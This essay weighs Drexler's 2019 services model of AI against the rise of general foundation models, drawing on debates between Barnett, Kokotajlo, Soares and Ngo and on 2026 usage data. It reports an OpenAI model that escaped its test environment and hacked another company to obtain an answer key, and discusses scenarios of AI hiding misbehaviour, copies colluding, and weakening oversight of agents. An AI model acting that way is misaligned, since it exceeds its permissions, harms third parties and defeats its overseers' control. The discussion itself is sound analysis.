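# General-Purpose Foundation Models and the Specialized-Services Picture of Advanced AI

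## What the 2019 services report claimed, and what a foundation model is

Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is a model of how very capable AI might arise and what form it would take. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in a technical report of about 200 pages in January 2019. In this model, advanced AI is a growing collection of systems that each perform some kind of task. The collection as a whole is generally intelligent, but no single system in it needs to be.

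A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such models came to dominate the field within a few years of Drexler's report, and at first sight they conflict with it. Drexler pictured many separately developed systems, but the industry built a few very large ones and reused them almost everywhere. People who study AI risk still disagree about whether this makes the report wrong, partly because they disagree about what Drexler claimed.

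### Services, agents and general intelligence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed to start from what AI developers visibly do, which is research and development, and from what their products do, which is perform tasks for clients. A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Much writing on AI risk in the 2010s, above all Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, had instead reasoned about artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent, meaning a system that chooses a sequence of actions toward a goal. The AGI agent would have goals of its own, could learn to do whatever people do, and might rewrite itself to become more capable. Drexler thought this picture was based too closely on human minds.

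Many readers learned of the report through a summary by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah (2019) defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and bounded time. Drexler's favorite example is translation. A good translator of chemistry books has to know chemistry, and a good translator of novels has to know a lot about people, so a superhuman translation system might know more about the world than anyone alive. Yet in a 2018 talk that shares the report's title, Drexler describes such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. It does nothing else, so he would call it superintelligent but not an agent.

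CAIS includes agents, which the report describes as "a class of service-providing products". A self-driving car counts as an agent because it plans and acts, and Drexler expected plenty of demand for such products. He objected to the idea that progress in AI needs an agent to drive it.

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can handle tasks that none of its existing services covers, because building a new service is also a task. He reasons that AI will gradually automate human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will gradually automate AI research. A collection that includes the service of developing new services can then extend itself to whatever a client asks for. For Drexler, this open-ended capacity to develop capabilities is general intelligence. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) says on a slide for a January 2019 workshop that the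 "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI.

Section 39 of the report describes more concretely how this might work. All possible tasks are laid out in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service is a tile that covers some region. The system represents each request as a point in the space and passes it to the nearest suitable service. If the point falls in a gap between tiles, the request goes to a second layer, which is slower and uses more resources, where an automated process trains a new service to fill the gap. A third layer uses still more resources and comprises the full process of AI research, which can search for new network designs and training methods. Services also pass their outputs to one another. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one service supplies a model of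 the world, another plans and a third decides. The combined system can be very competent even though each service pursues only a short-term goal.

### The bets on specialization

None of this strictly requires each service to cover only a small range of tasks, but Drexler expected most services to be fairly narrow, and he gave reasons.

One reason comes from how people acquire knowledge. An organic chemist, a financial manager and a mechanical engineer can train separately and at the same time because their subjects have little to do with one another. In section 38.3 of his report, Drexler extends this pattern to machines: "Loosely-coupled bodies of knowledge call for loosely-coupled learning processes". Part of the reasoning doesn't transfer well. Drexler says people *have* to specialize because they learn slowly and there is far too much to learn, but a machine that can learn chemistry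 and finance in the same training run doesn't have to. For machines he says only that "analogous considerations apply". Whether a system gains or loses efficiency by learning unrelated subjects together is an empirical question, and in 2018 there was little evidence on it.

Section 38.5 contains the line that critics most naturally quote: "Generality is a challenge, not a default." This was a fair description of AI in 2018. Drexler went on to forecast diminishing returns from trying to stretch one system over the full range of human knowledge, and added a stronger doubt, that it was hard to imagine what generalization by a single system could even mean on that scale. In the 2018 talk, he explained why he didn't think the idea was coherent. Training needs an objective, a score that measures whether the system has improved. For a system meant to become competent at organic chemistry, ancient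 Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, what would the score be, he asked, "and why do we think of that as one task?"

Networks that recognized faces were distinct from networks that classified images, and both were very different from networks that played Go. In section 39.2, Drexler wrote that it would be surprising if "any single network architecture" turned out to be optimal for Go moves, faces and English-to-French translation. This claim is only about architecture, the layout of a network before training, and two systems can share a layout and have nothing else in common. Even so, it has aged poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, notes that most leading general-purpose models now use one architecture, the transformer, and that it brought large gains in translation, image recognition and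 speech recognition. Drexler's claim could still be true if the transformer is not optimal for all three of his tasks, but that is a weak defense.

In section 17.5, Drexler considers a system that learns to drive only from roads. It will seldom see a child run after a ball, since that is rare on roads and common on playgrounds. He concludes that the car should draw on a separate component that has learned about people in many settings. One could equally conclude from the same need for broad knowledge that the driving system itself should train on playgrounds too.

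Shah raised a similar objection at the time. He thought deep learning had shown that one system trained from input to output tends to beat a structure of hand-divided parts, so he expected a unified agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once anyone could build one. Matthew Barnett later argued more fully that foundation models had made the forecast outdated.

### The passages that leave room for general models

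The report began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler circulated between 2016 and 2018, and he says in the preface that he made only a modest effort to harmonize them. The sections are still inconsistent, and several fit the later shift to general models much better than those described above.

The most important section is I.5, on separating function from implementation. Software engineers routinely describe a component by what it does for its users and leave open how it does it. Drexler proposed to treat AI the same way, starting from a desired behavior and then asking what could produce it. On this definition, a "translation service" can use any machinery, and two services can run on the same machinery and still be two services. Drexler's 2023 reassessment of the report relies on this reading. But the definition rules out very little, and a model of AI that fits any machinery can't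 also forecast what the machinery will be.

Two other passages concern cost. The main example in section 16 is a fleet of self-driving cars. If N cars pool their experience, the fleet needs only 1/N of the time to gather a given amount of it, and the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. A training run far too expensive for one car would add only a little to the cost of each car in a fleet of a thousand. Section 40.5 makes the same point about AI generally. Training can be very expensive and the resulting systems still cheap, because developers can spread the expense over an indefinitely large number of them. Foundation models spread their training costs in the same way, but these passages don't clearly show that Drexler foresaw such models. Section 16.7 is about agents that "share similar tasks", as cars in a fleet do, unlike a translator and a programmer. Section 40.5 also suggests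 that developers might build broad abilities by training narrower ones in parallel and then coordinating them.

Section 21 comes closest. In it, Drexler argued that a system can have a tightly limited task without having tightly limited knowledge, and he again used translation as evidence. Google researchers had trained a single network on twelve language pairs, with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, also called weights) than they had used for one pair. The shared network had 278 million parameters and performed nearly as well as the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside it, whatever language they came from. Drexler also discussed mixture-of-experts networks, in which a learned router activates only a few of many sub-networks for each piece of input, and he expected the boundaries between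 experts to be soft. He thought a module for chemistry textbooks would do better if it could draw on what others had learned from mathematics, and that developers would divide up the training to improve performance, not to limit what any part knew.

So the report does anticipate very broad knowledge inside a single system. But translating twelve language pairs is still one kind of service. I.5 permits unrelated services to share one set of weights, though no passage clearly predicts that they will.

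### How a foundation model works

Take one model that ends up in three products: a translation tool, a programming assistant and a customer-support chatbot for an online shop.

The developer of a foundation model begins with *pretraining*, the broadest stage of training. The developer collects an enormous quantity of text, including novels in French and English, public computer code with its documentation, and forum complaints about late parcels. The developer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to this average, and a confident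 wrong one adds a lot. After trillions of repetitions, the result is a *base model*.

This procedure supplies an answer to Drexler's question about organic chemistry and ancient Greek. The score is the accuracy of the predictions, and it is one task because people have written about both. If a French sentence stands before its English version, a network can predict the English well only by doing something close to translation. If a comment describes what a function should compute, good prediction of the next lines amounts to programming. Nobody has to list the tasks beforehand. (Tennis-playing robots are harder, since so little of what they need is written down.)

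Pretraining accounts for much of the development cost. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Fine-tuning* trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change or focus what it does. For the programming assistant, the developer might have the model write programs, then test them automatically and adjust the weights to favor programs that pass. For the chatbot, the shop might supply a few thousand well-handled conversations for the model to imitate. Both methods produce a modified copy of the base model, with slightly different weights and nearly all of the original knowledge.

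*Prompting* steers the model through the text it receives, without changing the weights. The translation tool may need only an instruction to translate the user's text into French. The shop could also use a prompt instead of fine-tuning. It would write a page of text, hidden from the customer, that explains the returns policy, sets a polite tone and tells the model to discuss only orders. Prompting is quick and costs little, and the task can be changed by editing the prompt.

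*Inference* means running the finished model. Each token of a reply requires another pass through the network, so the cost recurs with every use, while the developer pays for pretraining once. Developers now also use more inference to get better answers, by letting models write out long intermediate steps before they reply. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the progress of 2025 to this and to training after pretraining.

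Each company adds ordinary software around the model, such as a chat window, a content filter or access to the order database. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system that contains it, such as ChatGPT. A customer of the shop sees a support service and a programmer sees a coding service, and neither can tell from the outside that both services come from the same model.

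### From January 2019 to late 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, about a month after Drexler's report came out. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict text from web pages. It could also translate, summarize and answer questions to some extent, though mostly worse than specialized systems. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and users could often give it a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. Using one model for many jobs then began to look like a practical way to build products.

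Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" to convey that such a model is incomplete in itself and that other things are built on it. ChatGPT brought the approach to the general public in November 2022. As of late 2026, a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the leading general models, and each sells its few models for conversation, programming, research and office work alike. The models increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer.

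### Generality as a matter of degree

"General" has meant two things so far. Drexler's general intelligence is an open-ended capacity to develop new abilities, which a collection of services can have as a whole. A foundation model's generality belongs to a single set of weights, and a model is more general if it can perform a wider range of tasks and needs less extra training for each new one.

That scale has no natural point at which a model becomes "general-purpose". The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for models that can perform a variety of tasks, and it includes image generators, robot controllers and AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It counts models of this last type because researchers can adapt them to related problems, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where a small molecule will bind, or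 designing certain ring-shaped peptides. But AlphaFold 3 can't translate a sentence or answer a complaint about a parcel. It is broad by the standards of 2018 but looks specialized next to GPT-5. In Drexler's picture both are tiles, and GPT-5 is a much larger one.

### Three claims in one report

Drexler labeled CAIS "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" on the workshop slides. In section 4 of the report, he argues that the services model describes how developers already work, and that they would also be safer if they deliberately kept to it. He calls this coincidence fortunate, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they already do. The mixture of description and prescription also makes the report hard to assess, because it combines at least three separate claims.

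The first claim is that developers will build broad abilities out of many systems, each with its own training and competencies. Sections 38 and 39 support this claim, and it is the one that foundation models most directly challenge. The second is that AI will reach its users as services with defined tasks. The shop's chatbot fits that description whatever kind of model it runs on. The third, about safety, is that an arrangement of bounded services gives people better means of control than a single general agent would.

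The model in the running example conflicts with the claim about building, since one pretraining run lies behind all three products, but it fits the claim about delivery. Its implications for safety are less clear, because some of the protections Drexler lists depend on how a service is delivered and others depend on how developers build the systems. As an example of the first kind, a translation system that handles one text and then stops does not need a long-term plan, and this could hold even if the same weights also write software. For the second kind, Drexler wanted developers to limit what information each component learns from, train specialists on narrow curricula, and have independently developed critics check one another's work. He called diversity among systems essential to that kind of check, and a proposer and a critic that are two prompts to the same model are not obviously diverse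 in the way he needed.

Drexler did not think services were inherently safe. In section 14 of the report, he warns that they could strengthen bad actors and help someone build a dangerous agent, and in section 12.10 he concedes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents".

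## The case that foundation models refuted the forecast

Critics of the services report mostly attack its expectation that broad ability would come from many separately trained systems. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, made the milder version of their case in a 2023 post. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, argued that Drexler had the direction of the field backwards.

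### One training run per task

Barnett starts from his impression of Drexler's report, which he concedes may not be what Drexler intended. In this picture, developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing power as the task allows. Automation spreads from the tasks that need the least computation to those that need the most, and at some point there is enough of it to speed up AI research.

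Barnett thinks this picture made sense when training took as little computation as it did in 2018. At that scale, it hardly matters that one company trains a translator and another trains an image classifier, each from scratch. The picture stops making sense when adequate performance takes something like 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, because developers would have to repeat that computation for every new model. A developer does better to train one model broadly and then adapt it to each task with a little more computation. Barnett uses "general intelligence" for this ability of one large model to transfer what it has learned to almost any task, much as a person does when starting a new job.

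One commenter objected that Drexler had never limited services to narrow knowledge, citing section 21 of the report, which includes a multilingual translator. Barnett replied that his point was about shared costs, not breadth of knowledge. He thought the report had missed how far unrelated tasks can share them. This seems fair, since the cars in Drexler's fleet shared their training costs but all did the same thing.

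The idea of merging services was already available in 2019, though, when the economist Robin Hanson quoted an early critic of Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). The critic thought that if many services turned out to need similar faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient. Hanson wasn't convinced. He compared this to the question economists ask about when a company should make something itself and when it should buy it from others. Making it in-house makes sense when the work needs tight coordination with the rest of the business, but otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Most scholars now think Marx was wrong to expect capitalism to end in a few giant firms, so Hanson saw little reason to expect giant, unstructured AI systems either.

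### Automation in one lump

Hanson also distinguished two kinds of "lump". A task lump is a wide set of tasks that one system handles because splitting them up would be inefficient. An innovation lump is a single advance that delivers a large share of all progress at once. He read Drexler as arguing against big task lumps, and he had long argued that innovation rarely comes in big lumps. Barnett thinks foundation models do imply a big innovation lump, and he explains why using hypothetical numbers.

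Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Companies will start with the most profitable task and work down the list as economic growth gives them more to spend. People will keep doing a task worth $5 billion for a very long time. Suppose instead that general intelligence costs $999 billion to create, and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Automating the first task still costs $1 trillion, but automating a hundred tasks costs about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion, and the $5 billion task is worth automating as soon as the general model exists. The economy goes quickly from almost no automation to almost complete automation without any single machine taking over the world by outsmarting everyone.

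The example assumes that the first $998 billion buys nothing useful. Barnett admits that real generality comes by degrees, and that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2, so he restates the claim as a range. He guesses that a developer would need between five and ten orders of magnitude more training computation to get from a model that can barely automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything people do. If the answer is five, he expects a fast takeoff as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines it, in which world output doubles within one year before it has ever doubled over a complete four-year period.

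Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000, and ten is a factor of ten billion. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said training computation was growing roughly threefold a year. At that rate, five orders take about ten years and ten take about twenty-one. Progress spread over twenty-one years is not very lumpy. Better algorithms would shorten both figures, and another commenter objected to Barnett that progress should speed up sharply once AI does a large part of AI research. Barnett agreed that it might. He claimed only that a small increase in computation, with the algorithms held fixed, would not produce a sudden jump in generality. His view still implies that generality will rise steeply, and how fast it rises in calendar time depends mostly on how much AI speeds up its own development.

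### Few firms and few ancestors

General models have very high fixed costs, so Barnett infers that only a few firms can make them. He also makes the stronger claim that a firm even two orders of magnitude behind the leader would have effectively no market share. A commenter objected that this did not undermine Drexler's view, because he remembered Drexler saying that the whole ecosystem of services could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett accepted that CAIS is compatible with concentration, but he thought foundation models had made concentration nearly certain.

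Barnett still expects specialized AI, but for a different reason from Drexler's. A general model costs more to run than a small one, so after fine-tuning a company will want to compress it as far as the task allows. An AI chief executive might need as much generality as possible, while a translator could manage with far less. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about market share. If a modest model translates well enough, a firm well behind the leader should be able to sell translation. Barnett could answer that the leader will compress its own model and undercut the laggard, but then the outcome depends on prices, and the fixed cost of training no longer settles it.

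Most of the important AIs would then be modified versions of a few base models, and so much more closely related than Drexler's readers expected. Barnett notes that flaws in a base model could pass to the models built from it, but that a few developers are easier to control than many. He guesses that these two effects roughly cancel out.

Barnett says he still agrees with many parts of CAIS, "perhaps even the core elements", but that the model needs an update. He excuses Drexler for leaving out foundation models, since the report appeared just before GPT-2, and credits him with some correct predictions, including that there would be millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unified entity. Kokotajlo objected to that sentence.

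### The argument from identical copies

Kokotajlo argued that the "millions of AIs" are millions only in a trivial sense. OpenAI starts and stops copies of GPT-4 to meet demand, and every copy has the same weights. The copies therefore share the same memories from training, and an upgrade reaches all of them. Any values they have are nearly the same. Nobody had denied that an AI could be copied, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about a single powerful AI Drexler was partly answering, had always assumed that it would be. Kokotajlo argued that people who call a system "not a monolith" mean that it has factions, power struggles and parts that want different things, and he saw no source for such differences among copies of one model. He also thought Drexler's claim about how AI would be built had failed. Drexler had described modules that fit together like products and businesses in an economy.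 Kokotajlo said the field "totally could have gone that way", but instead there were three big labs with three big models.

Barnett granted that the identical copies were a significant point against Drexler, and said they were partly what his post was about. But he denied that the copies *act* as one entity, as the neurons in a brain do. The copies of GPT-4 in 2023 didn't plot together or coordinate over long periods, and each one was "just a bounded service", as Drexler had described. If some later GPT did take over the world, he expected it to happen because millions of copies had formed a coalition. He also pointed out that a copy's values vary with its prompt, and that nobody had yet watched large groups of copies work together, so the claim that they wouldn't form factions was a guess. As for modules, a human assistant can be a very general worker and still hold a specialized job. An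 economy of general workers has plenty of division of labor, and an economy of general models might too.

Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed partly about the meaning of "unified entity", and each thought the other was using the term loosely. But they also disagreed about how models would behave. Suppose two copies of a model negotiate a contract, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Their prompts give them opposed aims, and as long as the prompts govern what they do, Barnett is right that shared weights don't make them one party. Kokotajlo expected the prompt to matter less as models improved. Companies were already trying to train values into the weights, and he feared that training would also instill values nobody had chosen. In that case, the two copies might have more in common with each other than with either client. Having the same values wouldn't be enough to make them act together,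 since they would still have to communicate or correctly guess what the other would do, but it would remove one reason for conflict.

He has kept to this view. In the 2025 interview he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, and concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

Kokotajlo also objected to how Barnett was keeping score. Hardly anyone in 2019 had forecast that deep learning would be gone by 2023, so Drexler earned little by expecting it to stay. The better test was to set him beside a rival. Kokotajlo chose a scenario that Yudkowsky had posted in 2017, in which a single lab trains a system of neural networks, patches each sign of misbehavior, and keeps scaling it up until the system learns to hide what it is doing. He found this much closer to events than CAIS, mainly because the action takes place inside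 one lab and around one system. Barnett thought the hidden plotter was still speculation. He expected AI to improve itself by assisting researchers who slowly became unnecessary, and not through one network rewriting its own parts during training. (Kokotajlo's answer was that everyone expected the assisting stage, so it was no point for Drexler.)

### Doubts about dividing intelligence at all

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had criticized the services idea on different grounds a year earlier, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He writes a short dialogue with an imaginary Drexler and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one. The imaginary Drexler proposes splitting AI into separate services, none of which pursues its own goals about the future. Soares replies that either the split loses "the heart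 of intelligence" and the services are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. He adds that even if the divided systems were safe, somebody else's undivided system would probably overtake them first.

Foundation models seem to fit the second half of the dilemma, because a customer-support chatbot can now run on a model that also writes software and discusses chemistry. But Soares assumes, without arguing for it in the dialogue, that intelligence has a heart that a service either contains or lacks. Drexler's defenders can also reject the idea that a service has to be weak. They can accept services of any capability and rely on limited tasks and the difficulty of getting separate systems to collude.

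A commenter on Barnett's post raised a more practical worry. CAIS had seemed reassuring to him because people would loosen their supervision of each subsystem only as they came to trust it, and because the existing economy would always be slightly more sophisticated than the best general AI, leaving a rogue system little to exploit. He thought foundation models "probably" invalidate both assurances, since a single release can put a new general ability into every sector at once. He didn't rule out restoring those assurances, and he preferred one well-behaved general model used by many organizations to everyone training their own.

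### The forecasts in late 2026

Barnett's expectation of few firms has held up reasonably well, since only a handful of companies train the leading models, but his claim about laggards has done worse. OpenRouter, a platform that routes developers' requests to models from many companies, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026. Six of the nine most-used models that week were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The top two came from DeepSeek, which does not make the most capable models. Liu Xiaojie's fuller account, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (2026), notes that a year earlier eight of the nine had come from outside China.

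Liu reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money spent on coding on the platform, while DeepSeek's most popular model received 5.2%. So the laggards have a large share of use and a smaller share of revenue, and neither is close to zero. This doesn't strictly refute Barnett, who was talking about firms two orders of magnitude behind, and DeepSeek may not be that far behind. The figures also leave out the developers' own sales channels, consumer apps and private installations.

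OpenRouter's data give mixed evidence on whether general-purpose models are adopted for all tasks at once. The platform's weekly traffic grew about 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Yet software accounts for 40.2% of spending and writing for only 6.8%, although the same models can do both. The platform's appeal to developers explains only part of this gap.

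Kokotajlo said in 2023 that it would count in Drexler's favor if different companies owned millions of different fine-tuned versions of the biggest models. He didn't expect this and offered to bet against it, though he noted something similar among smaller open models such as Llama. The models at the top of OpenRouter's rankings are the developers' own releases, as he expected. But companies that customize a model for themselves often run it privately, where public rankings don't count it, so the rankings only weakly support his view.

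He also predicted that models would turn from services into agents, and on this point he has the stronger case. In *State of AI 2026*, OpenRouter estimates that agents' accounts sent 79% of its tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. "Just a bounded service" no longer describes most of that traffic well. In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo cites an OpenAI model that went far beyond a bounded service when it broke out of its test environment and hacked another company in search of an answer key. But that incident involved one system misbehaving on one task, while Barnett's denial was about millions of copies acting together.

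## The case that AI is still delivered as services

Drexler reassessed his own report section by section in 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. He concluded that his model of AI development "fits today's reality quite well", even though language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. On this view, a shop that buys a support chatbot is buying a service, even if the same base model also powers someone else's programming assistant.

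### What Drexler gave up and what he kept

Drexler conceded most on how developers would build AI. He "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", but language models showed him that a single general technology could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. In 2019 he had also complained that people who imagined an all-purpose agent assumed an enormous amount of machinery without explaining how it would work. Someone would still have to build the parts for chemistry, law and driving, he argued, so combining them in one agent saved no effort. Pretraining saves much of that effort because nobody has to design those parts one by one. Drexler accepted that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

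He also came to suspect that general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed. He expected people to build them even though he still thought they offered little that a set of services couldn't provide. A language model can play almost any character, including one that plans to conquer the world, which he called "far from reassuring".

Drexler kept the idea that one general technology can fill many distinct roles, writing that "Generality facilitates specialization." The shop could hardly afford to train a chatbot from nothing, but it can easily adapt a base model. Cheap general ability therefore makes specialized products practical for tasks far too small to justify their own training run. Barnett's arithmetic supports the same conclusion. He and Drexler mostly agree on the economics but differ over how much of the 2019 report still holds as a result.

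But the meaning of "specialization" has changed. Most of the specialists Drexler pictured in 2019 would have had little competence outside their own field, whereas a specialist in the 2023 sense can be a general system in a focused role. The shop's chatbot, for example, could probably still write a sonnet if prompted.

### How his expectations have fared

Drexler ended the reassessment with several testable predictions. He thought it "very likely" that leading language products would use several models, even for purely linguistic work. He was right about this: when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one. But both were general models from the same developer, so this gives little support to the older picture of a chemistry model working alongside a law model.

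He also expected services outside language, such as protein design, image generation and robot control, to keep growing and to use varied network designs and training methods. These services have grown, and the survey by Bengio and colleagues covers all three areas. Training methods have stayed more varied than network designs. AlphaFold 3 and many image generators learn by removing noise from corrupted examples, which is quite different from predicting the next token, but transformers now perform much of the computation in these systems too.

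Drexler's best forecast was that the most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and come to act like general agents. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes OpenClaw, software that gives an AI agent access to everything on a user's computer and lets it take many actions independently. Coordination between models has also become common, but often without specialists. In early 2026 Anthropic had a team of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. After two weeks it could compile the Linux kernel. The agents could divide up the work because a general model can take on whatever part it is given, which fits Drexler's 2023 view better than his 2019 view.

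Drexler attached two reassurances to this forecast, and they have held up less well. The first was that these agent-like services would be easier to monitor and control than a unitary agent. An agent like OpenClaw is a language model with ordinary software around it, so its owner can in principle log its actions, restrict its access or replace the model. But an owner who gives it access to the whole computer has given up the most obvious of these controls. The second was that bounded, incremental goals would make failures milder. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company was trying to get an answer key, and that bounded goal did not limit the means it used.

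Drexler also expected misaligned people to be a bigger threat than misaligned AI. A few years of incidents can't settle that.

### Why he still expects specialized models

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler argues that the computation needed for training favors many small models. Developers get the most from a given amount of computation if they increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, N. The computation needed is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it grows with N². A model one-tenth the size therefore takes one-hundredth as much computation to train. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion, or 10,000 models with 5 billion. Those 10,000 models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, a hundred times as many as the large model, and each would take far less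 computation to run.

The same rule creates a problem that he doesn't discuss. Each of the 10,000 small models needs one percent as much training text as the large model, and 10,000 separate fields can't each supply that much. The specialist models could share text, but then they would all spend much of their capacity learning the same English and common sense. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning copies of one small base model, but the specialists are then no longer developed separately.

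Drexler admits that specialization has so far had limited results, and he blames obstacles other than computation. Cardiologists can recognize a good answer about cardiology but seldom know how to train a model. AI companies know how to train models but seldom can judge answers about cardiology, so they concentrate on abilities they can judge and use themselves, above all programming. Drexler expects AI assistants to guide cardiologists through choosing data and testing the result. He also expects that "generality itself becomes a specialty" as large general models take over the work of directing specialized ones.

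His main example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain vision or language models. But a database isn't an AI service, and Biomni is at least as good an example of one general model using a lot of ordinary software.

### Intelligence as a resource

Drexler stated his view most broadly in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an article from around the turn of 2026: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." (He had Claude identify and summarize the core of his earlier articles, and then edited the result.) He points out that developers train a model and then deploy it, and that the deployed weights can stay frozen. People copy these weights, combine them with other models and put them to work in thousands of roles. For large projects, he recommends a structure like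 that of a human institution, in which competing systems draft plans, people choose among them with AI advice, other systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and still others check the results.

He also writes that compound systems, which have several components, "have become dominant". He cites a February 2024 article from Berkeley, which found that the best results increasingly came from such systems. This supports his 2019 forecast less than it seems to, because the components can be a search engine, a calculator and repeated calls to the same language model.

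It is hard to tell what prediction follows from the slogan about resources. Drexler allows that someone could use the resource to build a unified agent with goals of its own, and denies only that high capability requires one. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic reader's guide, describes his writing as a way to make readers aware of what people could build, which is neither a straight prediction nor quite a prescription. The guide also lists questions he says little about, including when people would want agents and what to make of very large models that only a few companies can afford. Agents and models of that size are two of the biggest differences between the field in 2026 and the one he described in 2019.

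### A proposal to return to specialists

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) favor specialists, as Drexler does, but they see an industry scaling up ever-larger generalists, while he thinks compound systems dominate. They propose changing course to "domain-specific superintelligence", by which they mean small language models that each exceed human ability in one field.

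They argue that running popular models has become a bigger energy burden than training them, and that models which write out long intermediate steps multiply the computation per question by orders of magnitude. They also argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields already have exact definitions and rules. In most other fields, they say, the structure stays implicit in the text, and models generalize poorly.

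Their remedy is to write the structure down first, for example as a knowledge graph, a network of facts that link one item to another. A medical graph might record that drug A blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down drug C. A program can follow the two links to produce an exercise (is it safe to take A with C?) and the reasoning that answers it. Longer chains give harder exercises. A small model trains on many of these exercises. When a user's question spans several fields, a front-end model splits it up, sends the parts to different specialist models and combines their answers. Because the exercises come from the graph, Belova and colleagues think this method can avoid "model collapse", the deterioration that can occur when language models train on text written by other language models.

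The energy argument seems sound, since a small model uses less energy per question and some could run on a phone, but the saving shrinks if the front-end model has to be large to understand what the user wants. The argument about depth is weaker. Google DeepMind's specialized mathematics systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, but general language models reached gold the next year, so a specialist's lead may not last long. Someone also has to build the graph, and much of what a good physician knows may not reduce to links between items. Belova and colleagues acknowledge that the symbolic AI of the 1970s struggled in messy, open-ended settings.

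The proposal is evidence against Drexler's view of the field, because researchers don't usually urge a field to do what it is already doing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) made a similar plea a month earlier.

### Whether anything could refute the services view

A program that can only translate is a service, and so is a general model that translates on request. An agent that runs a whole company may be one too, as long as somebody pays for the result. If any general model sold for a task counts as a service, then no way of building AI could show that Drexler was wrong.

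Richard Ngo, the early critic whom Hanson had quoted on merging services, anticipated this in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He worried that CAIS had replaced the fuzzy concept of AGI with "a fuzzy notion of 'service'". He thought the model needed each service to perform a specific known task, not just useful computation. Otherwise each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, even though the lobes together can be dangerous in all the usual ways. Ngo also thought that a system that had the faculties many tasks share, and could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, would be the sort of AGI that people already worried about rather than a service. A foundation model comes close to that description. By his standard the base model is not a service, though the shop's chatbot might be, since the shop has specified its task.

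Kokotajlo made a related complaint in the comments on Barnett's post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. He accused Barnett of a "motte-and-bailey" over the term "unified entity", meaning making an ambitious claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The same charge applies to anyone who forecasts many specialized systems and then only claims that customers buy AI to get things done.

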